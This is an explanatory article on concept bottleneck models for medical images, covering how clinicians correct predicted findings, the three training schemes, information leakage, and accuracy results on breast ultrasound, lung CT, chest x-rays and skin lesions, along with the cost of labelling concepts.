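# Concept bottleneck models in clinical imaging and the problem of information leakage

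## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why use one on medical images?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first estimates which of a fixed list of human-named concepts an input shows, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. On a medical image, a concept is a finding that a clinician can name and check, such as a spiculated (spiky) margin around a breast lesion, and the answer is usually a diagnosis or a severity grade. The list of concepts is the bottleneck because the second step receives information from the image only through it.

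Most neural networks that read images have no such stage. Developers train them end to end, from pixels to diagnosis, and the numbers in their inner layers need not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise. Researchers tried concept-based designs on faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived interest with *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their simple method resizes one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit toward the value an expert gave for that concept. They tried it on photographs of birds and on knee x-rays, where the task was to grade osteoarthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The literature has grown quickly since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100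 works in *What’s in the Bottle?*, about half of them from 2025.

The first part of the model, the concept encoder *g*, maps the image *x* to a list of concept values. The second part, the label head *f*, maps those values to the diagnosis, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). The encoder is typically a large network that people can't interpret, while developers tend to keep the head simple, often a single weighted sum. A CBM therefore lets people see how findings lead to a diagnosis, but the step from pixels to findings is as opaque as in any other network.

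### One breast lesion in numbers

Radiologists describe breast lesions using terms from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) built a CBM on five BI-RADS lesion properties and reduced each one to a yes-or-no question about whether it points toward cancer. An oval shape, an orientation parallel to the skin and a circumscribed (well-defined) margin count as benign signs, and any other shape, orientation or margin counts as suspicious.

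In an example with an invented lesion and invented weights, the encoder estimates from the image a probability of 0.20 that the margin is not circumscribed, 0.70 that the shape is not oval, and 0.40 that the orientation is not parallel. A linear head multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant.

| Finding | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after the correction |
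|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin not circumscribed | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Shape not oval | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Orientation not parallel | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Constant | | | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Sum | | | −1.1 | 1.3 |
| Malignancy score | | | 0.25 | 0.79 |

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1. Here *z* is −1.1 and the score is 0.25, so the model rates the lesion as probably benign. The score is low because, as the table shows, the suspicious shape adds 1.4 but the margin adds almost nothing.

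Evidence from breast ultrasound supports giving margin the largest weight. In *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that uses BI-RADS descriptors but is not strictly a CBM. They retrained it with one group of descriptors missing at a time. Leaving out margin reduced performance the most, lowering the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) from 0.824 to 0.781. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every malignant case is ranked above every benign one.

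A radiologist then looks at the image, sees a spiculated edge that the encoder missed, and changes the margin value from 0.20 to 1, leaving the other two values unchanged. The head recomputes the sum, and the score rises to 0.79 without any retraining.

This is a correction, which the technical literature calls an intervention. Someone replaces a predicted concept value with an expert's value, and the head recomputes the label. For a linear head over probabilities, *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the change in the sum from correcting one concept as (true value − predicted probability) × weight, in this case (1 − 0.20) × 3.0 = 2.4. Correcting a confident mistake on a heavily weighted finding therefore shifts the diagnosis a great deal, while confirming a prediction of 0.98 hardly shifts it. The radiologist's correction here was partial, because the shape and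 the orientation kept their predicted values.

The model's designer also chooses how far a correction moves the value. Bunnell and colleagues tested moving a wrong concept just over the threshold, to 0.51, and moving it to 0.99. For the lesion above, the same clinical judgment would give a malignancy score of 0.46 with the first method and 0.78 with the second.

A correction also changes only a number inside the model, as Koh and colleagues stress with the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may be a result of arthritis rather than its cause, so inducing it in a patient would not change the arthritis grade. Correcting the model's value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade, because swelling and arthritis are correlated.

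The correction works because the head has no other source of information. Some earlier breast-ultrasound systems predict BI-RADS descriptors alongside the diagnosis, as a second output of the same network. Their displays can look the same, but editing a descriptor does not change the diagnosis. In designs with a side channel, the head receives the concepts plus extra values that have no named meaning. A correction then affects the diagnosis, but the side channel may still carry the information that the clinician has just overruled.

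### Hard, soft and logit concepts

The lesion's concepts were soft, meaning the encoder passed probabilities between 0 and 1 to the head. With hard concepts, it passes only a yes or no for each. If the cut-off were 0.5, the head would receive 0, 1 and 0 for the same lesion, giving a score of 0.18, and these inputs would not show that the orientation prediction was quite uncertain.

Logit concepts are the unbounded scores that the encoder computes before the logistic function converts them into probabilities. The lesion's three logits would be about −1.39, 0.85 and −0.41, and the head would need different weights to use them. Logit concepts are awkward to correct because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues instead used the 95th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They accepted this difficulty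 because logits improved accuracy. On the bird photographs, the same design misidentified 19.9% of the birds with logit concepts and 22.4% with probabilities. They suspected that converting the logits to probabilities makes the model harder to train. Corrections, however, worked better with probabilities.

Some authors also use these names to indicate how the model was trained. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for a model whose two parts were trained separately, and "soft CBM" and "logit CBM" for models whose two parts were trained together.

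### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an image *x*, the expert's concept values *c* and the correct label *y*. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and training adjusts the model to make the total loss as small as possible. Koh and colleagues write L_C for the loss on a concept and L_Y for the loss on the label, and describe three training schemes.

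In independent training the two parts never meet. The encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the head learns to predict the label from the experts' true concept values:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here *i* counts the training examples and *j* the concepts. The weakness is that the head was trained only on clean zeros and ones, but in use it receives 0.20, 0.70 and 0.40 from an encoder that is sometimes wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing. It also credits independent training with the closest fit between the concepts and their human meaning.

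Sequential training removes the mismatch. The encoder learns exactly as before, developers then freeze it, and the head learns from its predictions:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

The head can now adapt to the encoder's errors. If the encoder predicts orientation poorly, the head can learn to give orientation little weight. The diagnosis still does not affect what the encoder learns.

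Joint training gives it that influence. Both parts learn at once, from a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors during training. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels lose their influence and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with a narrow layer in the middle. The result approaches that of sequential training as λ grows without limit. At intermediate values, the encoder may depart from the expert's definition of a concept if doing so reduces the diagnosis error by more than it increases the weighted concept error.

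The joint model's freedom helped on the bird photographs, where it misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.3% for the sequential model, 24.0% for the independent model, and 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. On the knee x-rays, the three schemes had similar error rates. But a low λ has a drawback that these error rates don't show. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the knee x-rays and then replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true ones, the error rose slightly instead of falling. The numbers labelled "bone spur" and so on no longer matched what the radiologists meant by those words, and the head had learned to rely on the altered meanings.

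### What a heatmap leaves open

The usual explanation tools in radiology are applied to a network that has already been trained. They draw a heatmap, or saliency map, over the image to mark the regions that mattered most to the prediction. Grad-CAM, one of the most common, traces gradients backward from the predicted class to the network's last convolutional layer. These maps are popular partly because they need no concept labels and work with most existing networks.

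A heatmap shows which region of an image a model used, but not which finding in that region. If it highlights the edge of the lesion in the example, the model may have used the margin or the shape, which occupy the same pixels, or a measurement mark if the sonographer left one there. *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mole. A dermatologist can spot the error at once if the heatmap highlights pen marks on the skin. But if it highlights the mole itself, even an experienced dermatologist may be unable to tell whether those pixels are clinically meaningful or merely correlate with the diagnosis.

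The maps may also not describe the model at all. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues distinguish an explanation's plausibility (whether it matches what a clinician expects) from its faithfulness (whether it matches what the model computed). They describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. Several popular methods still produced similar heatmaps, which mostly traced edges and textures in the image. The maps are not always plausible either. In a mammography study cited in the review, the hottest point of the map fell inside the lesion that experts had outlined in only 30% to 41% of cases, depending on the method.

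Researchers can also look for concepts in a trained network by fitting a small linear model, called a probe, to predict a concept such as "bone spur" or "black wing" from the network's inner activations. When Koh and colleagues did this with their standard bird network, the probes got 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even a successful probe doesn't give a clinician a way to correct a concept, because it is unclear how to change the network's activations so that only that concept changes.

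The CBM also has a weakness in this comparison, because a concept value has no location. A value such as "margin not circumscribed: 0.70" may be based on pixels far from the margin. Tonmoy, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, measured this in a CBM with 16 BI-RADS concepts. For concepts that describe the lesion itself, only 15% of the activation lay within the lesion area. A training penalty on activation in the wrong place raised the share to 82%, so explanations by concept and by location can work together.

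### The promise, and the argument from oversight

A CBM for medical images is meant to let a reader trace the diagnosis to the values of named findings only, and to let a clinician who disagrees with a finding correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes. Knab and colleagues add that when the model gets a case wrong, developers can check whether the encoder predicted a finding incorrectly or the head produced the wrong diagnosis from correct findings, and then fix the part at fault.

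Banerji and colleagues build a regulatory argument on this. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many AI-enabled medical devices, to be transparent enough for a human overseer to understand their limits and decide when to use them. Few established techniques achieve that. Hospital teams already do something similar when radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to plan a cancer patient's treatment. Few of them can read one another's raw data, so they discuss the case in shared intermediate terms such as tumour stage, grade and frailty. A CBM bases its prediction on the same kind of concepts. If it assigns the wrong tumour stage, the team knows immediately not to rely on its recommendation, and can enter the right stage and check the new one.

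The argument shows that CBMs suit the Act, but not that the Act calls for them. The law prescribes no particular method of explanation, and Durak and colleagues note that its individual right to an explanation of a decision does not cover medical devices. The deadline has also moved since Banerji and colleagues wrote in March 2025, when the technical standards for compliance were still being prepared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay of those standards among its reasons for amending the Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems embedded in medical devices.

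The argument for concept bottleneck models depends mostly on the assumption that the findings they display drive the diagnosis. Banerji, Chakraborti and MacArthur also co-wrote the paper in which Parisini and colleagues warn that a trained model can give only the illusion of being interpretable.

### When is a list of findings enough?

Whether the promise can hold depends first on the list of concepts, and we can use information theory to describe how. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because "heads" is already a good guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

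Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin after it is flipped and reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between the report and the coin is 1 bit. If the friend answers at random, it is 0. If the friend is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

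A clear photograph of the coin adds no information for someone who has heard the infallible friend, but it adds the missing 0.47 bits for someone who has heard the friend who is right nine times in ten. The information that one source adds when another is already known is called conditional mutual information. If we replace the coin with the diagnosis Y, the friend's report with the true concept values C, and the photograph with the image X, this quantity becomes I(Y;X|C), the information the image adds about the diagnosis for someone who already knows every finding on the list.

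*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept set as complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the image X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known. Completeness is relative to the image, so even a complete set cannot distinguish two lesions that look identical in the image but differ under the microscope.

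The three findings in the example are almost certainly not enough. Zhong and colleagues used six groups of descriptors, including calcifications and echo pattern, and accuracy fell when they left out any one group. The three-finding head would give the same score to two lesions with the same margin, shape and orientation but different calcifications, even if the image clearly showed the difference.

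The promise of a CBM depends on a complete concept set, though this assumption is usually unstated. With a complete set, a model can be as accurate as the image allows while using only the named findings. Knab and colleagues say that when the set is incomplete, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or passes through inside the concept values, where no reader can see it, which is called information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete sets as typical in real data, since expert labels are expensive and it is hard to know beforehand every concept a task will need.

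### Why so much of the evidence is about birds

Most tests of these models use CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) rather than ultrasound or x-rays. CUB is a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The task is to name the species. Koh and colleagues used 112 of the attributes as concepts. Because the labels for individual photographs were noisy, they set each concept by majority vote within a species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings.

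That clean-up matters when applying results from birds to patients, because it gives each species a single fixed list of attributes. As long as no two species share a list, the true concepts determine the label, so the set is complete by construction. Malignant breast lesions, however, differ among themselves in margin and shape, and some share their descriptors with benign ones. Koh and colleagues call their correction results on CUB optimistic because they assume that birds of one species always share the same attributes and that the person correcting the model never makes mistakes. To study incomplete sets on CUB, researchers have to withhold concepts deliberately, as Lai and colleagues did when they trained models on eighty different selections of 50 attributes.

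## Which clinical images have these models been built for, and how accurate are they?

Researchers have built concept bottleneck models for x-rays, ultrasound, CT scans and magnified photographs of skin. The meaning of an accuracy figure depends partly on whether the label head received only the concepts or also a side channel, because a model with a side channel can diagnose well while making little use of its concepts. It also depends on where the correct diagnoses came from. If radiologists made them by looking at the same findings that serve as concepts, those findings will probably predict the radiologists' diagnoses better than they would predict biopsy results.

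### Knee x-rays and ultrasound

Koh and colleagues ran an early clinical test of concept bottleneck models on knee x-rays. The label head received only the ten concepts, yet the models were about as accurate as an ordinary network trained on the same images, which was not true of their models for birds. The knee task suits the method because radiologists grade osteoarthritis largely by bone spurs and the width of the joint space, and both were among the concepts.

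Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues (2024) applied concept bottleneck models to ultrasound in *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis*. A fixed list of findings is harder to use here because an ultrasound scan of a child's abdomen may not show the appendix.

For breast ultrasound, the BI-RADS terms give developers a ready-made list of concepts. The model of Bunnell and colleagues predicts a lesion's shape, orientation and margin, whether it is anechoic (returns no echoes and so looks black), and whether the area behind it is unusually bright or dark. A lack of echoes counts as a benign sign, as does the absence of an unusually bright or dark area behind the lesion. The model codes these concepts as yes or no, which loses some detail. For example, a round mass and an irregular one both become "not oval".

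The network first proposes a region that may contain a lesion, then predicts the five descriptors for it, then predicts cancer. Bunnell and colleagues trained the cancer head on the predicted descriptors rather than the radiologists' descriptors. They also discuss a side channel, which could carry information about the whole breast, such as its density. Density is the strongest risk factor for breast cancer apart from age, and none of the five descriptors conveys it. A side channel could therefore improve the prediction, but the descriptors would then account for it less completely.

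### Lung nodules on CT

Lung nodules are small spots on a chest scan, some of which are early cancers. The standard research terms for describing them come from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans that several radiologists annotated independently. The radiologists scored six properties of each nodule from 1 to 5: subtlety (how easy it is to overlook), sphericity, margin, lobulation (rounded bulges in the outline), spiculation and texture. They also chose a category for internal structure (soft tissue, fluid, fat or air) and for calcification (six options, including "absent"), and rated how likely each nodule was to be malignant.

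*Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* (Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2026) used all eight properties as concepts and took the label from the malignancy ratings. It counted nodules with an average rating of 2 or less as benign and those with 4 or more as malignant. It excluded the 1,558 of 2,664 nodules in between, leaving 1,106 from 589 patients. On a test set of 158 nodules, the model's AUROC was 0.944. At the chosen threshold, it found 41 of the 47 malignant nodules and wrongly flagged 14 of the 111 benign ones.

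The concepts had almost nothing to do with this result. The network computes two scores and adds them:

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{\text{latent}} + g \cdot \text{score}_{\text{concept}}$$

The concept score depends only on the eight predicted properties, while the latent score depends on 256 unnamed image features, which form a side channel. The network learns the weight *g*. When Ali and colleagues set every concept value to zero in the trained model, the predicted probability of malignancy moved by 0.002 on average and no diagnosis changed. They conclude that the system is not a strict concept bottleneck model, and that the concepts mainly helped during training.

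Ali and colleagues restricted one version of their model to the concept score, which makes it more useful for judging concept bottlenecks. On the validation set of 162 nodules, its AUROC was 0.944, close to the 0.953 of a version that used only the unnamed features. But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and a clinic has to choose one. At thresholds that caught 44 of the 48 malignant nodules, the concepts-only version wrongly flagged 22 of the 114 benign nodules, compared with 10 for the unnamed-features version.

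These differences come from a single training run of each version, and results on small test sets can be misleading. When the researchers swapped the image encoder for another common type, the AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.946 on the validation set but rose from 0.944 to 0.979 on the test set. A gap of a point or two between designs therefore means little here. Training the full network without concept labels lowered the validation AUROC further, to 0.906. The encoder seems to have learned something useful about nodules from the labels, even though the final diagnosis bypassed the concepts.

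The concept predictions were uneven. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with the radiologists by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values from 0.19 for sphericity to 0.57 for subtlety. The model was right every time on internal structure, but this shows very little because all the test nodules belonged to the same category.

### Chest x-rays

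Two related systems for chest x-rays predict the label from the concepts alone. Both use MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest x-rays and their radiology reports. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) introduced XpertXAI, which predicts 17 concepts that a radiologist selected, such as a mass, a nodule or an enlarged heart. Software identified which concepts applied to each x-ray by searching its report for set phrases. A decision tree, a sequence of learned if-then rules, uses the predicted concepts to assign one of six labels: healthy, lung cancer, pneumonia, pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart).

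The dataset held 35,893 x-rays, with a tenth set aside for testing. XpertXAI scored an F1 of 0.866, against 0.740 for InceptionV3, an ordinary network of the same type as its concept encoder. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found), and it can't exceed the average of the two. The paper lists a precision of 0.555 and a recall of 0.731 for InceptionV3, so its F1 should be at most 0.643. The F1 scores of XpertXAI and two of its variants are also higher than their precision and recall allow, by smaller amounts. Unless the researchers averaged precision, recall and F1 in different ways, some of these figures are wrong, so the size of XpertXAI's advantage is uncertain.

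*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports more modest results. It used 40,083 x-rays, 11 concepts and six labels, with cardiac failure replacing cardiomegaly. XpertXAI scored an F1 of 0.680 and an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.612 and 0.683 for InceptionV3. The new model, XpertCausal, reached an AUROC of 0.797 with the same concept encoder as XpertXAI, so its improvement came entirely from the label head.

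Most label heads go directly from findings to disease. XpertCausal's head contains a model of how diseases produce findings, and works backwards from it. A radiologist first marked the link between each disease and each finding as strong, weak or absent. Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) has a strong link to pneumonia and no link to the other diseases, while opacities (hazy white areas) have weak links to pneumonia, cardiac failure and suspected malignancy. Training then adjusts the strength of the permitted links. For finding *k*, the model computes

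$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

Here *η* is the probability that disease *j* produces the finding, *λ* is the probability that the finding appears for some other reason, and the product runs over the diseases the patient has. The formula, called a noisy-OR, treats a finding as absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. If *λ* for opacities is 0.1, and *η* is 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for cardiac failure, the probability of opacities is 0.37 for a patient with pneumonia alone and 0.50 for a patient with both diseases.

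The head evaluates every combination of labels in this way. It uses Bayes' rule to combine how well each combination explains the predicted concepts with how common that combination was in the training data, which gives a probability for each disease. These probabilities were also better calibrated than the ordinary network's. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of disease was 0.008 for XpertCausal and 0.038 for InceptionV3.

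The radiologist's restrictions on the links improved accuracy. Without them, the AUROC fell to 0.763, and the model learned a sizeable link from pneumothorax to the finding "unremarkable". A collapsed lung does not make an x-ray look normal, so this link probably reflects a quirk of the reports.

### Skin lesions

Dermatologists examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and look for signs such as an irregular border or several colours. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024), in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*, tried to diagnose melanoma from such signs without training a new model. They tested their method on three public datasets, using 200 images from PH², 827 from Derm7pt and 3,445 from HAM10000. The task was to tell melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles).

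In the first step, a vision-language model, a network trained on paired images and text, scores how well the picture matches a description of each concept. A threshold turns each score into a yes or no. In the second step, a program writes the concepts into a prompt, and a large language model chooses between melanoma and nevus. The best vision-language model in the tests was ExpLICD, which its developers had already fine-tuned on dermatoscope images, so users don't have to train a model themselves, but the method still relies on that earlier training.

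The comparison model was a conventional concept bottleneck model that Patrício and colleagues trained on each dataset. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas the model detects) and specificity (the share of nevi it correctly identifies). Some of the balanced accuracies they report for the conventional model don't match the sensitivity and specificity listed alongside, so the table also gives a recalculated figure.

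| Balanced accuracy (%) | PH² | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional CBM, as reported | 70.1 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Conventional CBM, recalculated | 70.1 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| Two-step method, concepts only | 78.1 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Two-step method, with solved examples | 85.1 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

The concepts-only row shows the better of two openly available language models on each dataset. After the recalculation, the two-step method keeps its lead on Derm7pt only when the prompt includes solved examples, and that lead is just 0.4 points.

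The solved examples also change what the accuracy measures. Without them, the language model receives only the concepts. To add examples, the researchers search the training set for the images most similar to the patient's and put the concepts and diagnoses of those images into the prompt. On PH², a single example raised the balanced accuracy from 78.1% to 85.1%. The prompt then includes the diagnosis of the most similar training lesion, and that similarity may depend on features that no concept names. The examples can therefore carry information about the patient's image that the concepts don't, so the best figure in the table does not measure how well the concepts alone predict the diagnosis.

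Patrício and colleagues asked the vision-language models to pick the diagnosis directly, without using concepts, but did not train an ordinary network on these images. The best of these models scored 83.4% on PH², higher than the concepts-only method in the table, but the best scores on Derm7pt (77.6%) and HAM10000 (65.5%) were lower than that method's.

In *A Tool Bottleneck Framework for Clinically-Informed and Interpretable Medical Image Understanding*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare a relative of the concept bottleneck model with an ordinary network on another skin dataset, ISIC 2017, which has 2,000 training images. Their system runs software tools that each draw a map of one clinical feature, such as the lesion's outline or its network of pigment, and a neural network then diagnoses from the maps alone. Its AUROC for separating malignant from benign lesions was 0.775, against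 0.784 for the ordinary network, EfficientNet. A map holds much more information than a single value such as "irregular border", so the loss in a strict concept bottleneck may be larger than this small gap.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Many people assume that a model has to give up accuracy to become interpretable. The clinical comparisons give this only weak support.

| System | What the label head sees | Source of the label | AUROC | AUROC of the comparison network |
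|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules, concepts-only version | 8 concepts | Radiologists' ratings | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Chest x-rays, XpertXAI | 11 concepts | Radiologists' reports | 0.736 | 0.683 |
| Chest x-rays, XpertCausal | 11 concepts | Radiologists' reports | 0.797 | 0.683 |
| Skin lesions, tool bottleneck | Maps of clinical features | Diagnoses supplied with the images | 0.775 | 0.784 |

For lung nodules, the comparison network is the version that used only the unnamed features for diagnosis. The concept models scored about one point lower than the comparison networks on lung and skin images, but did better than the ordinary network on chest x-rays.

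A bottleneck can improve accuracy, even though an ordinary network given the same image could in principle learn the same function. The concept labels give the encoder more detailed feedback on each training image than a diagnosis alone, but they require expert time or automatic labelling. Built-in clinical knowledge helps most when examples are scarce. When trained on only four labelled patches of lymph-node tissue, Liu and colleagues' system was about 64% accurate and EfficientNet about 57%.

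The chest x-ray result may also be partly due to a weak baseline. InceptionV3 scored 0.683 on the diseases, but the same architecture, trained on the same x-rays to predict concepts, averaged 0.801 and reached 0.865 for an enlarged heart. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest better training might have raised the ordinary network's score.

A more general reason for caution is that the label often restates the concepts. Cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart, and "enlarged heart" was one of XpertXAI's concepts. "Effusion" was a concept for pleural effusion. The concepts and diagnoses came from the same reports, so a radiologist who had decided that a patient had pneumonia could mention the findings that fit. For the lung nodules, the radiologists who rated spiculation also rated malignancy. In such data, almost by definition, the concepts contain nearly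 all the information needed to predict the label, much as they do for the birds, so a bottleneck should lose little accuracy.

Biopsy results are a harder test because tissue under the microscope can contradict what the image suggests. The HAM10000 images that Patrício and colleagues used all had biopsy-verified diagnoses. The conventional concept bottleneck model missed 49 of the 100 melanomas in the test set. Without an ordinary network trained on the same images to compare it with, we can't tell how many of those misses the bottleneck caused.

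Reported accuracy also depends on which cases are included. Ali and colleagues excluded lung nodules with middling malignancy ratings, more than half of the total, from their accuracy figures, although these are the nodules on which a radiologist would most want a second opinion. When they ran the full model on the middling nodules of the test patients, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the radiologists' average ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

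A bottleneck seems to reduce accuracy only slightly when the findings nearly determine the label, and may reduce it more when they don't. Even in the lung data, where the AUROCs were almost equal, the concepts-only version produced more than twice as many false positives at a clinically sensible threshold.

### Results from other hospitals

A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital's scanners and radiologists, so its accuracy on new patients from that hospital may not carry over to another. Few studies of explainable models establish whether it does, and few explainable models have their explanations built in. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026), Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. In 305 of them (82%), researchers explained the model after training it, mostly with heatmaps or scores for the importance of each input. Only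 21 (5.7%) relied purely on models that were interpretable by design, including simple linear models and decision rules. Another 45 combined the two approaches. The review excluded dermatoscope images, so it does not cover the skin systems.

About half of the studies (193) reported validating their explanations, usually by asking clinicians whether an explanation made sense, which does not measure a model's accuracy elsewhere. A hundred studies combined public datasets with private hospital data, and some of these trained a model on one source and tested it on the other. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a smaller review of 14 studies, found that six used models that were interpretable by design, but that tests on outside data remain uncommon.

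Both chest x-ray models described above were trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, and Rafferty and colleagues list outside datasets as future work. Liu and colleagues also tested their system on tissue patches from several hospitals, where it reached 92.3% accuracy against 88.6% for EfficientNet. Their main results give one figure for each model, so they don't show how much of this lead remains at a hospital outside the training data.

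The concepts-only method of Patrício and colleagues used the same pair of pretrained models, without retraining, on the three skin datasets. Its balanced accuracy was fairly steady, at 78.1%, 78.6% and 76.0%. These results offer some indirect encouragement, and would count as evidence of transfer if ExpLICD's developers had used none of those images for fine-tuning.

Ali and colleagues ran the clearest test on LNDb, a separately collected and annotated set of CT scans. They kept the model and its threshold fixed and applied them to 536 nodules from 194 scans. The AUROC fell from 0.944 to 0.787, and the model missed 27 of 74 malignant nodules, compared with 6 of 47 before. Noisier labels may explain some of the fall, since 20 of the 27 missed nodules got their malignant label from a single radiologist. But the diagnoses came almost entirely from the side channel, so the test can't show how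 much accuracy would have fallen if the model had used only the eight concepts.

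## What do concept labels cost, and can cheaper ones replace them?

A concept bottleneck model learns from both diagnoses and concept values. Hospital records usually contain the diagnoses, but they describe the concepts only in free text, if at all, so experts normally have to go back and fill in a form for each image. This limits how many images and concepts a model can learn from. Researchers have tried to replace some or all of this work with disease statistics, partly labelled datasets, radiology reports and vision-language models.

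### What a careful label takes

Lai and colleagues needed trustworthy findings for breast ultrasound because they were studying what happens when an expert corrects a model. Their form has six fields: shape, margin, orientation, posterior acoustic features (how bright or dark the area behind the lesion looks), echo pattern and calcifications. The options in these fields add up to 24 yes-or-no indicators. Margin allows several answers, since an edge can be both angular and indistinct, while the other fields allow only one each.

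A breast radiologist and a breast sonographer, with 8 and 9 years of experience, filled in the form independently under one set of BI-RADS rules. They could mark a field as not assessable. A senior reader with 16 years of experience settled every disagreement. None of the three knew the pathology result, the final diagnosis or any model's prediction. Blinding matters because a reader who knows a lesion was malignant may be more likely to call its edge irregular, and the label would then partly reflect the diagnosis.

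Two readers labelling six fields on each of 1,000 images would make 12,000 judgements. If they disagreed on a fifth of the fields, the senior reader would have to settle another 1,200. At ten seconds each, the total would be about 37 hours of specialist work. The disagreement rate and the ten seconds are illustrative guesses, and the true figure could easily be several times higher, since the margin field alone requires six separate decisions. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) measured how far an alternative method reduces the number of labels, but they say a prospective study is still needed to measure the working time saved.

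Each collection needs labeling only once if the labels are public. Lai and colleagues plan to release their labels for the two public collections they used, but the hospital that owns the images in their third collection doesn't permit the release of those images. A new list of concepts or a new kind of scan requires new labels.

### How often readers disagree

Specialists agree much more on some findings than on others, and a second reader is a waste of money where they nearly always agree. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model*, a study of lung lesions on CT, reports Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. It was 0.89 for cavitation (a hole inside the lesion), 0.51 for spiculation and only 0.27 for lobulation. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, pairs of readers agreed 95% of the time on external retraction,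 where the nodule pulls on nearby structures, but 64% of the time on the lesion's margin. Unlike kappa, these percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so agreement on the margin is weaker than 64% suggests.

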